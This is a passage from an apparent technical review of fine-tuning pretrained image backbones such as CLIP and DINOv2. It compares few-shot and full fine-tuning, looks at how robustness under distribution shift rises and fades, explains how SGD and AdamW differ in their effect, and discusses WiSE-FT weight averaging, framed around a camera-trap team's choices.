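On EuroSAT, nine combinations of learning rates gave accuracies between 42.5% and 71.0%, with a mean of 60.0%. The averaged classifier reached 70.2%, close to the best single one, without requiring anyone to know in advance which combination was best. On a set of aircraft photographs, where all nine did about equally well, the averaged classifier reached 63.4%, 1.5 points above the best of them. Averaging works only if the range of learning rates includes some good settings, and Luo and colleagues used a separate dataset to find the centre of that range. It also requires $N$ training runs, which is practical with so few images.

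Cross-validation may be good enough for setting a single number on frozen features, though full fine-tuning needs several settings and is far more sensitive to them. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Blending Ratio Is Not Where the Performance Is*, studied classifiers that mix CLIP's text vector for a class with the mean feature vector of that class's labelled images. Choosing the mixing ratio by leave-one-out cross-validation gave accuracy within 0.9 points of a ratio tuned on the test set. The type of classifier mattered more than the tuning. Two linear probes that needed no validation images beat even the test-tuned mixture, by 1.5 and 1.9 points on average over 4,800 combinations of dataset, backbone and sample.

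### Full fine-tuning with a handful of images

With settings averaged in this way, FEWTRANS reports that full fine-tuning of ten backbones gave average accuracies on the task itself from 68.9% for ResNet-50 to 85.3% for the mid-sized DINOv2. The other five backbones pretrained on ImageNet-1K scored between 77.4% and 78.0%, despite different architectures and training methods. The backbones pretrained on more data did better.

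The choice of adaptation method mattered less than the choice of backbone. With CLIP's image backbone, linear probing averaged 77.2%, full fine-tuning averaged 81.0%, and seven methods that train small additions or selected weights averaged between 81.2% and 82.3%. Even without the outdated ResNet-50, the gap between the best and worst backbones was modestly larger than the gap between methods, at 7.9 points compared with 5.1. Most of the gap between methods comes from linear probing's low score.

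Surprisingly, full fine-tuning works even with tens of millions of weights and only a few dozen images. The learning rates partly explain why. In the DINOv2 experiments, the best rate for the head was between 50 and 5,000 times the best rate for the backbone, depending on the dataset, so the head adapted quickly while the backbone changed slowly. Luo and colleagues also measured how far the weights moved, and found much smaller changes under full fine-tuning than under LoRA. They suggest that the network avoids overfitting because it stays close to its pretrained weights.

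*Prompt Tuning Vision Language Models with Margin Regularizer for Few-Shot Learning* (2025) found that two methods based on full fine-tuning, including WiSE-FT, did poorly against lighter methods when given five classes with one image each. Different hyperparameter choices may explain why other studies found full fine-tuning more effective, since results with one image per class are very sensitive to these choices.

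These results are compatible with the case for linear probing under shift, because FEWTRANS measures accuracy on new images from the same dataset. Even in ImageNet-Sketch, one of its ten tasks, the training images are sketches. The theory of feature distortion also predicts that full fine-tuning will have lower ID error when the pretrained features are imperfect. The gap fits that prediction, since full fine-tuning led by about 8 points on diseased leaves and on quick drawings, which are unlike most web photographs, but by only 0.4 on flowers.

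Small weight changes also do not show that a network will be robust. In the last layers, full fine-tuning changed the features more than LoRA did, even though it changed the weights less. If the features of unfamiliar images do not change in a matching way, the head will no longer fit them. Luo and colleagues leave tests on shifted images to future work.

### Few-shot studies that test shifted images

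In the most direct comparison, Wang and colleagues adapted CLIP's ViT-B/16 using 16 ImageNet images per class, starting from the text-based head, and tested it on ImageNet-V2, Sketch, A and R.

| Layers trained | When training stopped | ID accuracy | OOD accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Head only | chosen checkpoint | 71.5% | 60.7% |
| All | last checkpoint | 72.3% | 59.3% |
| All | chosen checkpoint | 72.6% | 60.9% |
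| Top 4 of 12, and head | chosen checkpoint | 73.4% | 61.8% |

In the first two rows, full fine-tuning again raises ID accuracy and lowers OOD accuracy. But the OOD drop disappears when full fine-tuning stops after 3 passes over the data rather than 50. In Kumar and colleagues' experiments, a better stopping point closed only a small part of a much larger gap. The text-based head probably explains the difference, since the theory predicts little distortion when fine-tuning starts from a head that already fits.

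To pick the checkpoint without validation labels, Wang and colleagues searched a web collection for about 50 images per class by name. These images are noisy (a search for "lemon" returned a lemon-yellow umbrella), and accuracy on them falls throughout fine-tuning, so choosing by that accuracy alone would mean never fine-tuning at all. They therefore combine it with training accuracy:

$$\text{score}_t = \frac{2\,\Delta_{\text{train}}\,\Delta_{\text{web}}}{\Delta_{\text{train}} + \Delta_{\text{web}}}.$$

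Each $\Delta$ is the accuracy at checkpoint $t$ minus the lowest accuracy at any checkpoint. The score is zero for the checkpoint that does worst on either set of images. It is highest where training has raised one accuracy without yet lowering the other much.

The same rule helped DINOv2 more. Full fine-tuning with the last checkpoint gave 77.0% ID and 55.6% OOD accuracy. Choosing the checkpoint instead raised OOD accuracy to 58.5%, and training only some of the top layers as well raised it to 60.6%. Wang and colleagues report that their conclusions also hold on DomainNet, Living-17, Entity-30 and FMoW.

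Their results also show that ID accuracy is a poor predictor of robustness in this setting. Among the methods trained without extra web images, the one with the highest ID accuracy (74.3%) fine-tunes both of CLIP's encoders, but it scored only 58.2% on the shifted sets. Its OOD accuracy was a point lower with 16 images per class than with 4. An earlier paper, *Fully Fine-tuned CLIP Models are Efficient Few-Shot Learners* (Liu, Li and Yu, 2024), found that plain fine-tuning was hardly better than zero-shot CLIP under shift, at 57.6% against 57.2%. Adding penalties that preserve CLIP's original behaviour and averaging the fine-tuned weights with the original ones raised accuracy under shift to 60.7%.

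Apart from methods that add web images to the training set, nearly all the trained networks in these two studies score between 57% and 62% on the shifted sets. Methods often differ by one percentage point, and the choice of when to stop training alone changes the score by more than that. Such a ranking is therefore a poor basis for choosing a method, especially for camera traps, where CLIP has no comparable zero-shot classifier to start from.

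### Checks for a small team

A team with 1,370 frames can't draw 600 new samples, but it can repeat the test several times, holding out different cameras each time. Splitting by camera matters because frames from one camera share a background, and a random split would put that background in both the training and test sets.

The useful number is the difference between two methods on the same split. If the differences over $n$ splits have mean $\bar{d}$ and standard deviation $s$, an approximate 95% interval is

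$$\bar{d} \pm t_{n-1}\,\frac{s}{\sqrt{n}},$$

where $t_{n-1}$ is 2.78 for five splits. Suppose LP-FT beats linear probing by 2, −1, 4, 1 and 3 points on five splits. The mean is 1.8 points and the standard deviation 1.9, so the interval runs from −0.6 to 4.2. LP-FT is probably better, but the team can't rule out that the two are equal. The true uncertainty is somewhat larger, because the splits share most of their training frames.

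Averaging over settings is a sensible default when the interval is too wide to choose between them, and some evidence suggests it also helps under shift. In *Improving Robustness of Foundation Models in Domain Adaptation with Soup-Adapters*, Roschkowski (2025) trained several small adapters with randomly chosen settings on frozen CLIP and DINOv2 backbones, then averaged their outputs. With 2 to 16 images per class, the average was more accurate than any single adapter and more robust on ImageNet's shifted test sets. The adapters can also be merged into one, so the team would not have to run several networks on each frame.

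## More images and longer training: how full fine-tuning gains and loses robustness

With 16 ImageNet images per class, CLIP did better under distribution shift when fine-tuning stopped after 3 passes over the data than after 50. The question of when to stop also arises with full datasets, where there is far more to learn and training usually takes many more updates.

### Robustness that peaks and fades

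Andreassen and colleagues measured ID and OOD accuracy after every pass over the fine-tuning set. They fine-tuned six ImageNet networks, from AlexNet to a wide ResNet-50, on CIFAR-10 and tested them on CIFAR-10.1. They also fine-tuned BiT networks, a family of large ResNets pretrained on up to 300 million JFT images, on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet.

In the pretrained networks, ID and OOD accuracy increased together. Effective robustness $\rho$ started near zero, rose to a peak, and declined as accuracy approached its final level. Networks trained from scratch on the full datasets had no significant $\rho$ at any point in training.

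How much effective robustness $\rho$ declined depended on the shift. One BiT network pretrained on JFT and fine-tuned on ImageNet ended with none on ImageNet-V2 but still had some on ImageNet-R and ObjectNet. Andreassen and colleagues could not explain the difference, but it fits Cohen-Wang and colleagues' finding that pretraining helps mainly on images unlike the fine-tuning set.

Larger networks and those pretrained on more data generally had higher peaks. When networks were pretrained on random subsets of JFT, the peak on CIFAR-10.1 rose with subset size up to 32 million images and then levelled off. All those networks received the same number of pretraining updates, which may have limited the benefit of the largest subsets. Training on ImageNet-1K between ImageNet-21K pretraining and CIFAR-10 fine-tuning lowered the peak by about a point.

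At its peak, a network also makes different mistakes from those of standard networks. For 4.8% of ImageNet's test images, no standard network gave the correct label. The BiT network at its peak got a tenth of these right, 237 images spread over 198 classes. By the end of training, its errors overlapped with the standard networks' errors about as much as the standard networks' errors overlapped with each other.

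The fade is not a reason to stop training at the peak, because OOD accuracy was still rising at that point.

### How much of the peak comes from the measure

The shape of the curve depends partly on how $\rho$ is calculated. Andreassen and colleagues fitted a baseline for CIFAR-10.1 with $w = 0.832$ and $b = -0.474$, in the notation used earlier. If a network's OOD accuracy always equalled its ID accuracy, its $\rho$ would be the gap between its ID accuracy and the baseline.

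| ID accuracy | Baseline OOD accuracy | $\rho$ of a network with no drop |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 16.4% | 3.6 points |
| 50% | 38.4% | 11.6 points |
| 80% | 66.4% | 13.6 points |
| 95% | 87.8% | 7.2 points |
| 98% | 94.1% | 3.9 points |

Even this ideal network would seem to gain robustness and then lose it as it trained. Andreassen and colleagues therefore also expressed $\rho$ as a share of the available gap. This share had no peak and mostly declined slowly throughout fine-tuning. The loss of robustness is therefore real, but the early gain is largely an effect of the scale.

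In the ImageNet experiment, Andreassen and colleagues used linear probing on the pretrained BiT networks, which trains only the head and leaves the features unchanged. Feature distortion therefore can't explain why effective robustness on ImageNet-V2 faded. On CIFAR-10, they compared linear probing with full fine-tuning for the six smaller networks and found about the same $\rho$. Fitting a head ever more closely to the fine-tuning set seems to be enough to lose effective robustness on a mild shift.

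### Hard images and other attempts to keep it

Andreassen and colleagues then varied the training images instead of the training time. They ranked CIFAR-10's training images by difficulty, using a score that estimates how reliably networks classify an image correctly when it is left out of their training data. They trained a ResNet-18 on the 5,000 easiest, the 5,000 hardest or 5,000 random images, with 500 per class in each set.

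Hard images gave the highest $\rho$ and easy images the lowest, both for a pretrained network and for one trained from scratch. This is the only case where the from-scratch network gained effective robustness. But training on hard images also led to lower ID accuracy than training on random images. The hard images may resemble the test set more, since CIFAR-10.1 is somewhat harder than CIFAR-10, and they may also be more varied. The experiment can't separate these explanations, and it used only one run of each kind.

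Several attempts to keep a high $\rho$ at high accuracy failed:

- Mixing ImageNet images into the fine-tuning batches stopped the network from forgetting ImageNet but did not preserve $\rho$. Without the mixing, a ResNet-18's ImageNet accuracy fell from 69% to 39% by the time it reached 92% on CIFAR-10. With it, the network kept 63%.
- Reusing the pretrained ImageNet head, by matching its 1,000 classes to CIFAR-10's ten, made no significant difference. Penalizing movement away from that head's weights did not help either.
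- Starting with all the images and gradually dropping the easy ones had no effect. Switching a well-trained network to hard images raised $\rho$ but lowered ID accuracy.

The result with mixed-in images matters in practice because a network can still perform well on its pretraining task but lose its advantage under the distribution shift of interest.

### No fade on camera traps

Ramanujan and colleagues tested whether the advantage from pretraining also fades during fine-tuning on iWildCam. They fine-tuned ImageNet networks on all 129,809 frames for 12 passes and compared each network's performance on new cameras with the trend line for pretrained networks. If the advantage had been fading, the networks would have dropped further below that line with each pass, but they stayed scattered around it with no particular trend.

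The kind of shift is a more likely explanation for the difference than shorter training. The iWildCam runs were longer, with about 97,000 updates compared with about 78,000 in the usual CIFAR-10 runs of Andreassen and colleagues. New cameras bring new viewpoints and backgrounds, as ObjectNet does, and some effective robustness also survived on ObjectNet. Still, iWildCam results scatter enough around their line that a small loss of effective robustness could go unnoticed.

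For the camera-trap team, this means a full training run on many frames won't necessarily erode the benefit of an ImageNet backbone, though the risk may vary with the backbone and training recipe.

### Eight variants of ImageNet

In the experiments so far, OOD accuracy kept rising even while $\rho$ fell. Hwang, Cheung and colleagues (2024), in *Large Pretraining Datasets Don't Guarantee Robustness after Fine-Tuning in Image Classification*, found cases where OOD accuracy collapsed. Their benchmark, ImageNet-RIB, uses eight variants of ImageNet. Five are V2, A, R, Sketch and ObjectNet. The other three are synthetic, made by turning photographs into cartoons, turning them into drawings, and corrupting them with effects such as noise and blur.

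They fine-tuned a network on one variant, measured how its accuracy changed on the other seven, and repeated this for all eight. The score is the average change, which is the relative robustness $\tau$ measured against the network before fine-tuning. Every network in the main comparison had already been fine-tuned on ImageNet-1K after pretraining, so it started with a working ImageNet head. The standard recipe was ten passes with SGD (stochastic gradient descent) at a learning rate of 0.001.

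| Backbone | Pretraining data | Average accuracy before | Change, full fine-tuning | Change, linear probing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | ImageNet-1K, AugReg recipe | 42.7% | +1.3 | +0.7 |
| ViT-B/16 | ImageNet-21K | 50.1% | −0.1 | +0.4 |
| ViT-B/16 | ImageNet-21K, AugReg recipe | 57.8% | −5.5 | −0.3 |
| ViT-B/16 | OpenAI, 400 million pairs | 60.6% | −38.0 | −2.0 |
| ViT-B/16 | LAION-2B, 2 billion pairs | 61.5% | −38.1 | −2.0 |
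| ResNet-18 | ImageNet-1K | 28.8% | −5.2 | −7.3 |
| ResNet-50 | ImageNet-1K | 41.0% | −5.2 | −11.2 |

The LAION-2B network started nearly 19 points ahead of the ImageNet-1K network and ended about 21 points behind it, at 23.4% against 44.0%. Repeating the test with three random seeds gave almost identical changes, so the reversal was not due to chance.

Linear probing prevented most of the loss of robustness in the image-text networks, but it harmed the two ResNets more than full fine-tuning did. Hwang and colleagues do not explain why. Linear probing freezes the backbone but still trains the head, and some variants cover only about 200 of the 1,000 classes, so training on them may disturb the scores for the missing classes. This can be only part of the explanation, because the transformers faced the same problem.

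### What the collapse depends on

Hwang and colleagues also fine-tuned the networks on ImageNet's 50,000 validation photographs to test whether the unusual style of drawings and cartoons caused the losses. These photographs cover all 1,000 classes and come from the same source as those the networks had just been trained on. The LAION-2B network still lost 16.2 points on ImageNet-V2, 32.5 on ImageNet-R and 32.0 on ImageNet-Sketch, while the ImageNet-1K network gained between 0.4 and 2.9 points on the same three sets. Neither an unfamiliar style nor missing classes can explain the LAION-2B network's losses.

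The loss grew with the amount of image-text pretraining data. In a separate test, Hwang and colleagues used CLIP-type ViT-B/32 networks with text-based heads and without the extra round on ImageNet. Average accuracy fell by 7.3 points for the network pretrained on 100 million pairs, 23.8 for 400 million and 33.0 for two billion. Fine-tuning reversed the order of the three networks.

Some of the smaller losses partly reflect a low starting point. A ResNet-50 pretrained on YFCC-15M lost only 2.6 points, but its average accuracy had started at 15.3%. Architecture or training recipe also matters, since a ConvNeXt pretrained on LAION-2B lost 16.9 points, while a ViT-B/16 lost 37.4.

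Ordinary overfitting does not seem to be the cause. The OpenAI and LAION-2B networks learned the fine-tuning images more slowly than the ImageNet-21K network did, yet their OOD accuracy dropped early in training. Choosing the checkpoint that did best on held-out images from the fine-tuning set did not help. The LAION-2B network still lost 40.4 points, slightly more than with a fixed ten passes.

Hwang and colleagues also varied the number of images per class. When they fine-tuned the LAION-2B CLIP network on small subsets of ImageNet, accuracy fell severely on both ImageNet and the shifted sets. The drop was smaller with larger subsets. When they fine-tuned image-text networks on subsets of the eight variants, OOD accuracy likewise collapsed with very few images and partly recovered with more. The OOD accuracy of the supervised ImageNet-21K network instead declined gradually as the fine-tuning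 set grew.

The size of the fine-tuning set therefore matters, as they conclude, but a larger set makes some backbones more robust and others less. These experiments used one main fine-tuning recipe, and changing it mattered even more than the size of the set.

### The same networks with another recipe

SGD changes each weight $w$ in proportion to its gradient $g$, the direction and rate at which the loss changes with that weight:

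$$w \leftarrow w - \eta\, g,$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate. (In practice, SGD usually averages recent gradients, which is called momentum.) AdamW, the most common alternative, also divides by the typical size of recent gradients:

$$w \leftarrow w - \eta\, \frac{m}{\sqrt{s} + \epsilon},$$

where $m$ is a running average of $g$, $s$ is a running average of $g^2$, and $\epsilon$ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. AdamW also applies weight decay, which the formula leaves out. If a weight's gradient stays steady, $m$ and $\sqrt{s}$ are about the same size, so the weight moves by about $\eta$ per update however large the gradient is. A learning rate of 0.001 is therefore a different setting in the two methods.

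Hwang and colleagues repeated their main test with AdamW at two learning rates. The accuracies below are averages over the eight variants, calculated by adding the reported changes to each network's starting accuracy.

| Pretraining data of the ViT-B/16 | Before | SGD, 0.001 | AdamW, 0.00001 | AdamW, 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-1K | 42.7% | 44.0% | 44.4% | 12.2% |
| OpenAI, 400 million pairs | 60.6% | 22.6% | 54.9% | 2.0% |
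| LAION-2B | 61.5% | 23.4% | 56.7% | 5.4% |

With AdamW at a learning rate of 0.00001, the LAION-2B network lost 4.8 points instead of 38.1 and still fitted the fine-tuning images almost perfectly. CLIP networks that kept their text-based heads lost 0.9 to 2.6 points, compared with more than 31 under SGD.

Hwang and colleagues stress that the ranking by loss persists, with the OpenAI and LAION-2B networks still losing the most. The ranking by final accuracy does not persist. After the gentler recipe, the LAION-2B network is about 12 points more accurate under shift than the ImageNet-1K one, so a team would be right to prefer it. The claim that more pretraining data leaves a network worse off after fine-tuning therefore depends on the SGD recipe.

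Lowering SGD's learning rate to as little as 0.00005 slowed the loss of robustness, but by the time the LAION-2B network had fitted the fine-tuning images, it had still lost far more than the 5.5 points that the ImageNet-21K network lost. Weight decay increased the loss from 38.1 points without it to 59.3 at the strongest setting, perhaps because it moves the weights away from their pretrained values.

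### Why SGD harms some backbones

Kumar, Shen and colleagues (2022), in *How to Fine-Tune Vision Models with SGD*, had already found that the choice of optimizer affects accuracy much more under distribution shift than on in-distribution images. They fine-tuned seven backbones on five tasks: Living-17, DomainNet, FMoW, Camelyon17, and Waterbirds, in which most training photographs of waterbirds have water in the background. For each method, they tried six learning rates and chose the one with the highest in-distribution accuracy.

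| Backbone | ID accuracy, SGD | ID accuracy, AdamW | OOD accuracy, SGD | OOD accuracy, AdamW |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-B/16 | 90.0% | 92.1% | 67.9% | 76.0% |
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | 89.7% | 93.7% | 66.8% | 82.2% |
| DINO ViT-B/16 | 89.1% | 90.3% | 68.2% | 70.7% |
| ConvNeXt-Base, ImageNet-21K | 91.6% | 92.2% | 77.3% | 79.5% |
| Supervised ViT-B/16, ImageNet-21K | 90.6% | 91.1% | 75.8% | 75.6% |
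| BiT ResNet-50, ImageNet-21K | 89.8% | 89.9% | 73.1% | 73.6% |
| BiT ResNet-101, ImageNet-21K | 90.9% | 90.9% | 74.6% | 74.5% |

Of the seven backbones, the larger CLIP network has the lowest OOD accuracy under SGD and the highest under AdamW. The two CLIP networks lose the most accuracy when SGD is used instead of AdamW, while the supervised transformer hardly changes. ImageNet-RIB found the same division two years later.

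Kumar and colleagues traced the problem to the first layer, which turns image patches into vectors. In the newer backbones, this layer's gradients were much larger than those of the other layers when fine-tuning began. SGD uses one learning rate for every layer, so a rate high enough for the rest of the network changes the first layer too much. AdamW divides updates by gradient size, which evens out how much each layer changes.

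They tested the explanation by freezing only the first layer, which holds about 0.7% of the weights in a ViT-B/16. This raised SGD's average OOD accuracy across all seven backbones from 72.0% to 76.7%, slightly above AdamW's 76.0%. It made little difference to AdamW (76.5%), as one would expect if AdamW already avoids the problem.

The large gradients seem to come from how the backbone was pretrained. Kumar and colleagues pretrained the same ResNet once with SGD and once with AdamW. Only the AdamW version had unusually large first-layer gradients, and only that version did badly when they fine-tuned it with SGD. A mismatch between the pretraining and fine-tuning optimizers appears to matter more than the architecture.

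This probably explains part of the ImageNet-RIB collapse, in which the early layers of the OpenAI and LAION-2B networks changed unusually much. It can't explain all of it, because supervised transformers pretrained with AdamW mostly work well enough when fine-tuned with SGD. On Living-17, whose images come from ImageNet, SGD usually even did better than AdamW for the backbones pretrained on ImageNet-21K, by 3.7 points for the ConvNeXt.

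### Newer work on optimizers

Recent studies of language models support choosing a fine-tuning optimizer that suits the one used in pretraining. Liu, Wang and Zhang (2026), in *Optimizer-Model Consistency*, compared AdamW with Muon, a newer optimizer that makes each update about equally strong in every direction of a weight matrix. Among networks that learned the new task equally well, those fine-tuned with the same optimizer used in pretraining forgot less of their pretraining. SGD could learn the new task reasonably well but forgot much more.

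Their analysis starts from how a change $\Delta$ in the weights affects the pretraining loss. Pretraining ends close to a minimum, where the slope is nearly zero, so for small changes

$$L_{\text{pre}}(\theta_0 + \Delta) \approx L_{\text{pre}}(\theta_0) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\Delta^\top H\, \Delta.$$

Here $\theta_0$ is the pretrained weights and $H$ describes how sharply the loss curves in each direction. Doubling the change in the weights quadruples the damage, which is why the learning rate matters so much. A change of the same size does more damage in directions where the loss curves sharply. Liu and colleagues argue that different optimizers leave networks with different curvature, and that fine-tuning with the optimizer used for pretraining tends to avoid the more damaging directions. The formula holds only for small changes, so it can't describe a 38-point drop in detail.

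Qu, Huang and Horvath (2026), in *Can Muon Fine-tune Adam-Pretrained Models?*, found that a mismatched optimizer makes a network more sensitive to the strength of the updates. This lowers the best learning rate, and the result is worse even at that rate. Restricting the updates with LoRA narrowed the gap between Adam and Muon on language tasks and on image classification with CLIP's ViT-B/32. None of these tests measured accuracy under a natural shift.

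The amount of pretraining data may also affect the result. *Pretraining Data Scale Reverses the Muon-AdamW Fine-Tuning Gap* (2026) finds that which optimizer, Muon or AdamW, produces language models that fine-tune better depends on how much data they were pretrained on. It links the difference to how well a network tolerates small changes to its weights. If image-text networks tolerate such changes less well as their pretraining data grow, that would help explain the ranking in ImageNet-RIB, but this is an extrapolation from text to images.

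### What a fixed recipe measures

When a comparison fine-tunes every backbone with the same recipe, the results partly reflect how well that recipe suits each backbone. SGD with a learning rate of 0.001 is standard for ImageNet classifiers, while people who fine-tune CLIP usually choose AdamW with a learning rate around 0.00001. ImageNet-RIB's main table uses the SGD recipe for both families, and most of the difference between them disappears with the AdamW recipe.

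Comparisons of fine-tuning methods have the same weakness. When Liu and colleagues kept only the learning rate at which each method learned most, they reproduced the common finding that LoRA forgets less than full fine-tuning. When they included every rate they tried, full fine-tuning did better, because a lower rate also made it forget less.

Tuning by ID accuracy doesn't fully solve the problem. Wortsman, Ilharco and colleagues (2021), in *Robust fine-tuning of zero-shot models*, fine-tuned CLIP's ViT-B/16 on ImageNet for ten passes with AdamW. Learning rates of 0.00003 and 0.000003 gave ImageNet accuracies only 0.3 points apart, but accuracy under shift differed by as much as 8 points. Increasing the rate from 0.0000001 to 0.00003 raised ImageNet accuracy by 5 points but lowered accuracy under shift by 8, so tuning on ImageNet accuracy alone would have favoured the less robust network.

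Andreassen and colleagues, by contrast, found that the learning rate hardly affected the rise and fall of $\rho$ in a wide ResNet-50 fine-tuned on CIFAR-10. Their network had supervised ImageNet pretraining and was tested on a mild shift, so it had much less robustness to lose than CLIP has on drawings.

### When more pretraining data helps and when it hurts

On iWildCam, more pretraining data raised the trend line until the dataset reached the size of ImageNet-1K, and CLIP networks lay on that same line. In ImageNet-RIB's main test, the networks with the most pretraining data ended up the least accurate. The results are compatible because the two experiments differed in three conditions.

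The most obvious difference is the size of the fine-tuning set. Ramanujan and colleagues used 129,809 frames, while several of the ImageNet variants have between 7,500 and about 50,000 images. The backbones also differ, as most of the iWildCam networks were supervised and convolutional, whereas the collapse affected image-text networks. Finally, the recipe used for ImageNet-RIB was poorly suited to those image-text networks.

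Neither a small fine-tuning set nor large-scale pretraining causes a collapse by itself. When Wang and colleagues fine-tuned CLIP on 16 ImageNet photographs per class, its accuracy under shift rose about two points above its zero-shot level, even after 50 passes. The LAION-2B network had already been fully fine-tuned on 1.28 million ImageNet photographs before the benchmark began, and it averaged 61.5% on the eight variants, compared with 53.5% for a LAION-2B network with only a text-based head.

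That average includes a loss on ImageNet-R, where the fine-tuned network scored 68.8% and the zero-shot one 80.6%. Most of the gain came on ImageNet-V2 and on the three synthetic sets, which are altered copies of ImageNet photographs. A large fine-tuning set protects against collapse, but it doesn't preserve all of the backbone's zero-shot accuracy.

The severe losses therefore seem to require large-scale image-text pretraining, a small fine-tuning set and an aggressive recipe together. It is still unclear how many images make an aggressive recipe safe. Fine-tuning a LAION-2B network on increasing numbers of camera-trap frames with both recipes would answer this for the team, but neither study did so.

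### Image count, updates and diversity

"More training" can mean more images, more updates or more varied images, and many experiments change several of these at once. With a fixed number of passes over the data, adding images also adds updates and usually some variety.

| Experiment | Number of images | Number of updates | Kind of image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Andreassen and colleagues, after each pass | fixed | varies | fixed |
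| Ramanujan and colleagues, after each pass | fixed | varies | fixed |
| Andreassen and colleagues, easy, hard or random images | fixed | fixed | varies |
| Hwang and colleagues, images per class | varies | varies unless passes are adjusted | varies somewhat |
| Hwang and colleagues, across the eight variants | varies | varies | varies |

The pass-by-pass measurements come closest to isolating the effect of the number of updates. In them, robustness fades on CIFAR-10.1 and ImageNet-V2 but not on iWildCam. The test with 5,000 images isolates the effect of the kind of image, but it can't separate the effect of difficulty from that of diversity.

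The images-per-class tests rule out too many updates as the reason the image-text networks lost more robustness on smaller sets. The number of passes was constant, so smaller sets meant fewer updates. A better guess is that the first updates cause much of the loss and that later ones, on enough different images, reverse some of it. This would also fit the early drop in OOD accuracy.

If the number of updates is kept constant instead, a network trained on 1,370 frames would have to pass over them more than 1,100 times to match the 97,000 updates of the full iWildCam recipe, and it would probably memorize them. No single comparison is fair in every respect, so a study of training-set size should report results for both equal passes and equal updates.

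The effect of the fine-tuning images' style is also hard to isolate. On DomainNet, Li and colleagues found lower OOD robustness after fine-tuning on real photographs (64%) than on infographics (73%) or quick drawings (72%). The test images may account for this difference, because the network trained on photographs was tested on drawings and infographics, while the others were tested partly on photographs. The results therefore don't establish that a team should train on images unlike the pretraining data.

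### Signs of trouble

Most of these problems don't show up in ID accuracy, but a camera-trap team can look for them in other ways:

- Accuracy on a few held-out cameras falls while accuracy on the training cameras keeps rising. The team should check this during the first pass too, because the image-text networks in ImageNet-RIB lost much of their robustness early.
- Accuracy on the backbone's original task drops sharply. Under the SGD recipe, the LAION-2B network lost an average of 28.5 points on ImageNet itself, while the ImageNet-1K network gained 0.6. A stable score is only mildly reassuring, since networks that kept most of their ImageNet accuracy still lost their effective robustness on CIFAR-10.1.
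- The first layer has much larger gradients than the other layers before fine-tuning starts. Measuring this takes a few batches and no training, and it suggests using AdamW or freezing that layer.
- Repeated runs with different random seeds disagree. For CLIP fine-tuned with SGD on DomainNet, Kumar and colleagues report a 90% confidence interval of ±18 points for OOD accuracy, compared with ±1.1 for AdamW.
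- The network can't fit its own training images. With AdamW at 0.001, the OpenAI network in ImageNet-RIB reached only about 50% on the images it was training on, which points to a learning rate that is far too high.
- Two learning rates give nearly the same ID accuracy. With a CLIP-type backbone the lower one is usually the safer choice, and a test on held-out cameras can confirm it.

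## Methods that keep pretrained robustness during fine-tuning

Lowering the learning rate or stopping training earlier limits how much full fine-tuning can harm robustness, but it can also limit what the network learns about the new task. Several methods are designed to avoid this trade-off. Some combine the pretrained and fine-tuned networks, and others restrict how the weights can change during training.

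### Averaging old and new weights

WiSE-FT, the simplest of these methods, averages the pretrained and fine-tuned networks weight by weight:

$$\theta = (1-\alpha)\,\theta_{\text{pretrained}} + \alpha\,\theta_{\text{fine-tuned}}.$$

The averaged network is the same size as the original, so running it takes no extra compute. Trying another value of $\alpha$ requires a test on validation images but no new training.

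In 2021, Wortsman and colleagues introduced a method for CLIP and similar networks that averages the weights of the network before and after fine-tuning. Fine-tuning a large CLIP network on ImageNet raised its ImageNet accuracy from 76.6% to 86.2%, but lowered its average accuracy on five shifted test sets from 73.3% to 68.6%. An equal average of the two networks' weights did better than either network on both measures, with 86.8% on ImageNet and 76.9% on the shifted sets.

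When fine-tuning changes only the head, averaging the weights of the zero-shot and fine-tuned networks is the same as averaging their class scores. In such experiments, the zero-shot network had a wider gap between its top two scores on shifted images, and the fine-tuned network had a wider gap on ImageNet photographs. When the two disagreed, the averaged scores therefore tended to favor the network that was more reliable on that type of image.

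Averaging weights can fail when every layer has changed. For example, take the network $f(x) = vBx$, where $v$, $B$ and $x$ are single numbers. The weights $v = B = 1$ and $v = B = -1$ both give $f(x) = x$, but their average is $v = B = 0$, which outputs zero for every input. Similarly, averaging two deep networks trained from random weights typically gives accuracy no better than chance.

The method therefore needs a path of low loss between the two sets of weights. Such a path usually exists because fine-tuning starts from the pretrained weights and stays near them. In Wortsman and colleagues' ImageNet experiments, accuracy along the straight line between the two sets of weights was always at least as high as the weighted average of the two networks' accuracies, but this has not been proved to hold in general.

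When a backbone has no zero-shot head, averaging pretrained and fine-tuned weights requires a substitute for the pretrained model. For MSN, Singh and colleagues used a linear-probing network as the substitute and averaged its weights with those of an LP-FT network (linear probing followed by full fine-tuning). A camera-trap team with an ImageNet backbone can therefore use the method too.

### Choosing the mixing weight

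The team must choose $\alpha$ using images from familiar cameras. Wortsman and colleagues' accuracies for CLIP's ViT-B/16, fine-tuned on ImageNet, show that this can work well.

| $\alpha$ | ID accuracy | OOD accuracy, average of five sets |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (zero-shot) | 68.3% | 58.1% |
| 0.25 | 77.8% | 63.0% |
| 0.40 | 80.5% | 63.5% |
| 0.50 | 81.7% | 63.0% |
| 0.65 | 82.6% | 61.4% |
| 0.75 | 82.6% | 59.8% |
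| 1 (fine-tuned) | 81.3% | 53.8% |

Choosing the $\alpha$ with the highest ID accuracy gives a value between 0.65 and 0.75 and OOD accuracy of about 60% or 61%. A more cautious rule is to choose the smallest $\alpha$ in the table that at least matches the fine-tuned network's ID accuracy of 81.3%. That gives 0.5, where OOD accuracy is 63.0%, half a point below the best value. Compared with choosing the highest ID accuracy, this rule lowers ID accuracy by 0.9 points and raises OOD accuracy by 1.6 to 3.2 points, because ID accuracy is nearly flat around its peak while OOD accuracy is already falling there.

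Wortsman and colleagues recommend 0.5, an equal average, when nothing else is known, but it isn't always a good choice. For a large transformer pretrained on JFT-300M, it lowered ImageNet accuracy by 2.5 points, whereas 0.8 lowered it by at most 0.2 and still raised accuracy under shift by 2.2 points. For BASIC-L, an image-text network with a stronger zero-shot classifier than CLIP, the equal average was slightly less accurate under shift than the model without fine-tuning (83.4% against 84.1%).

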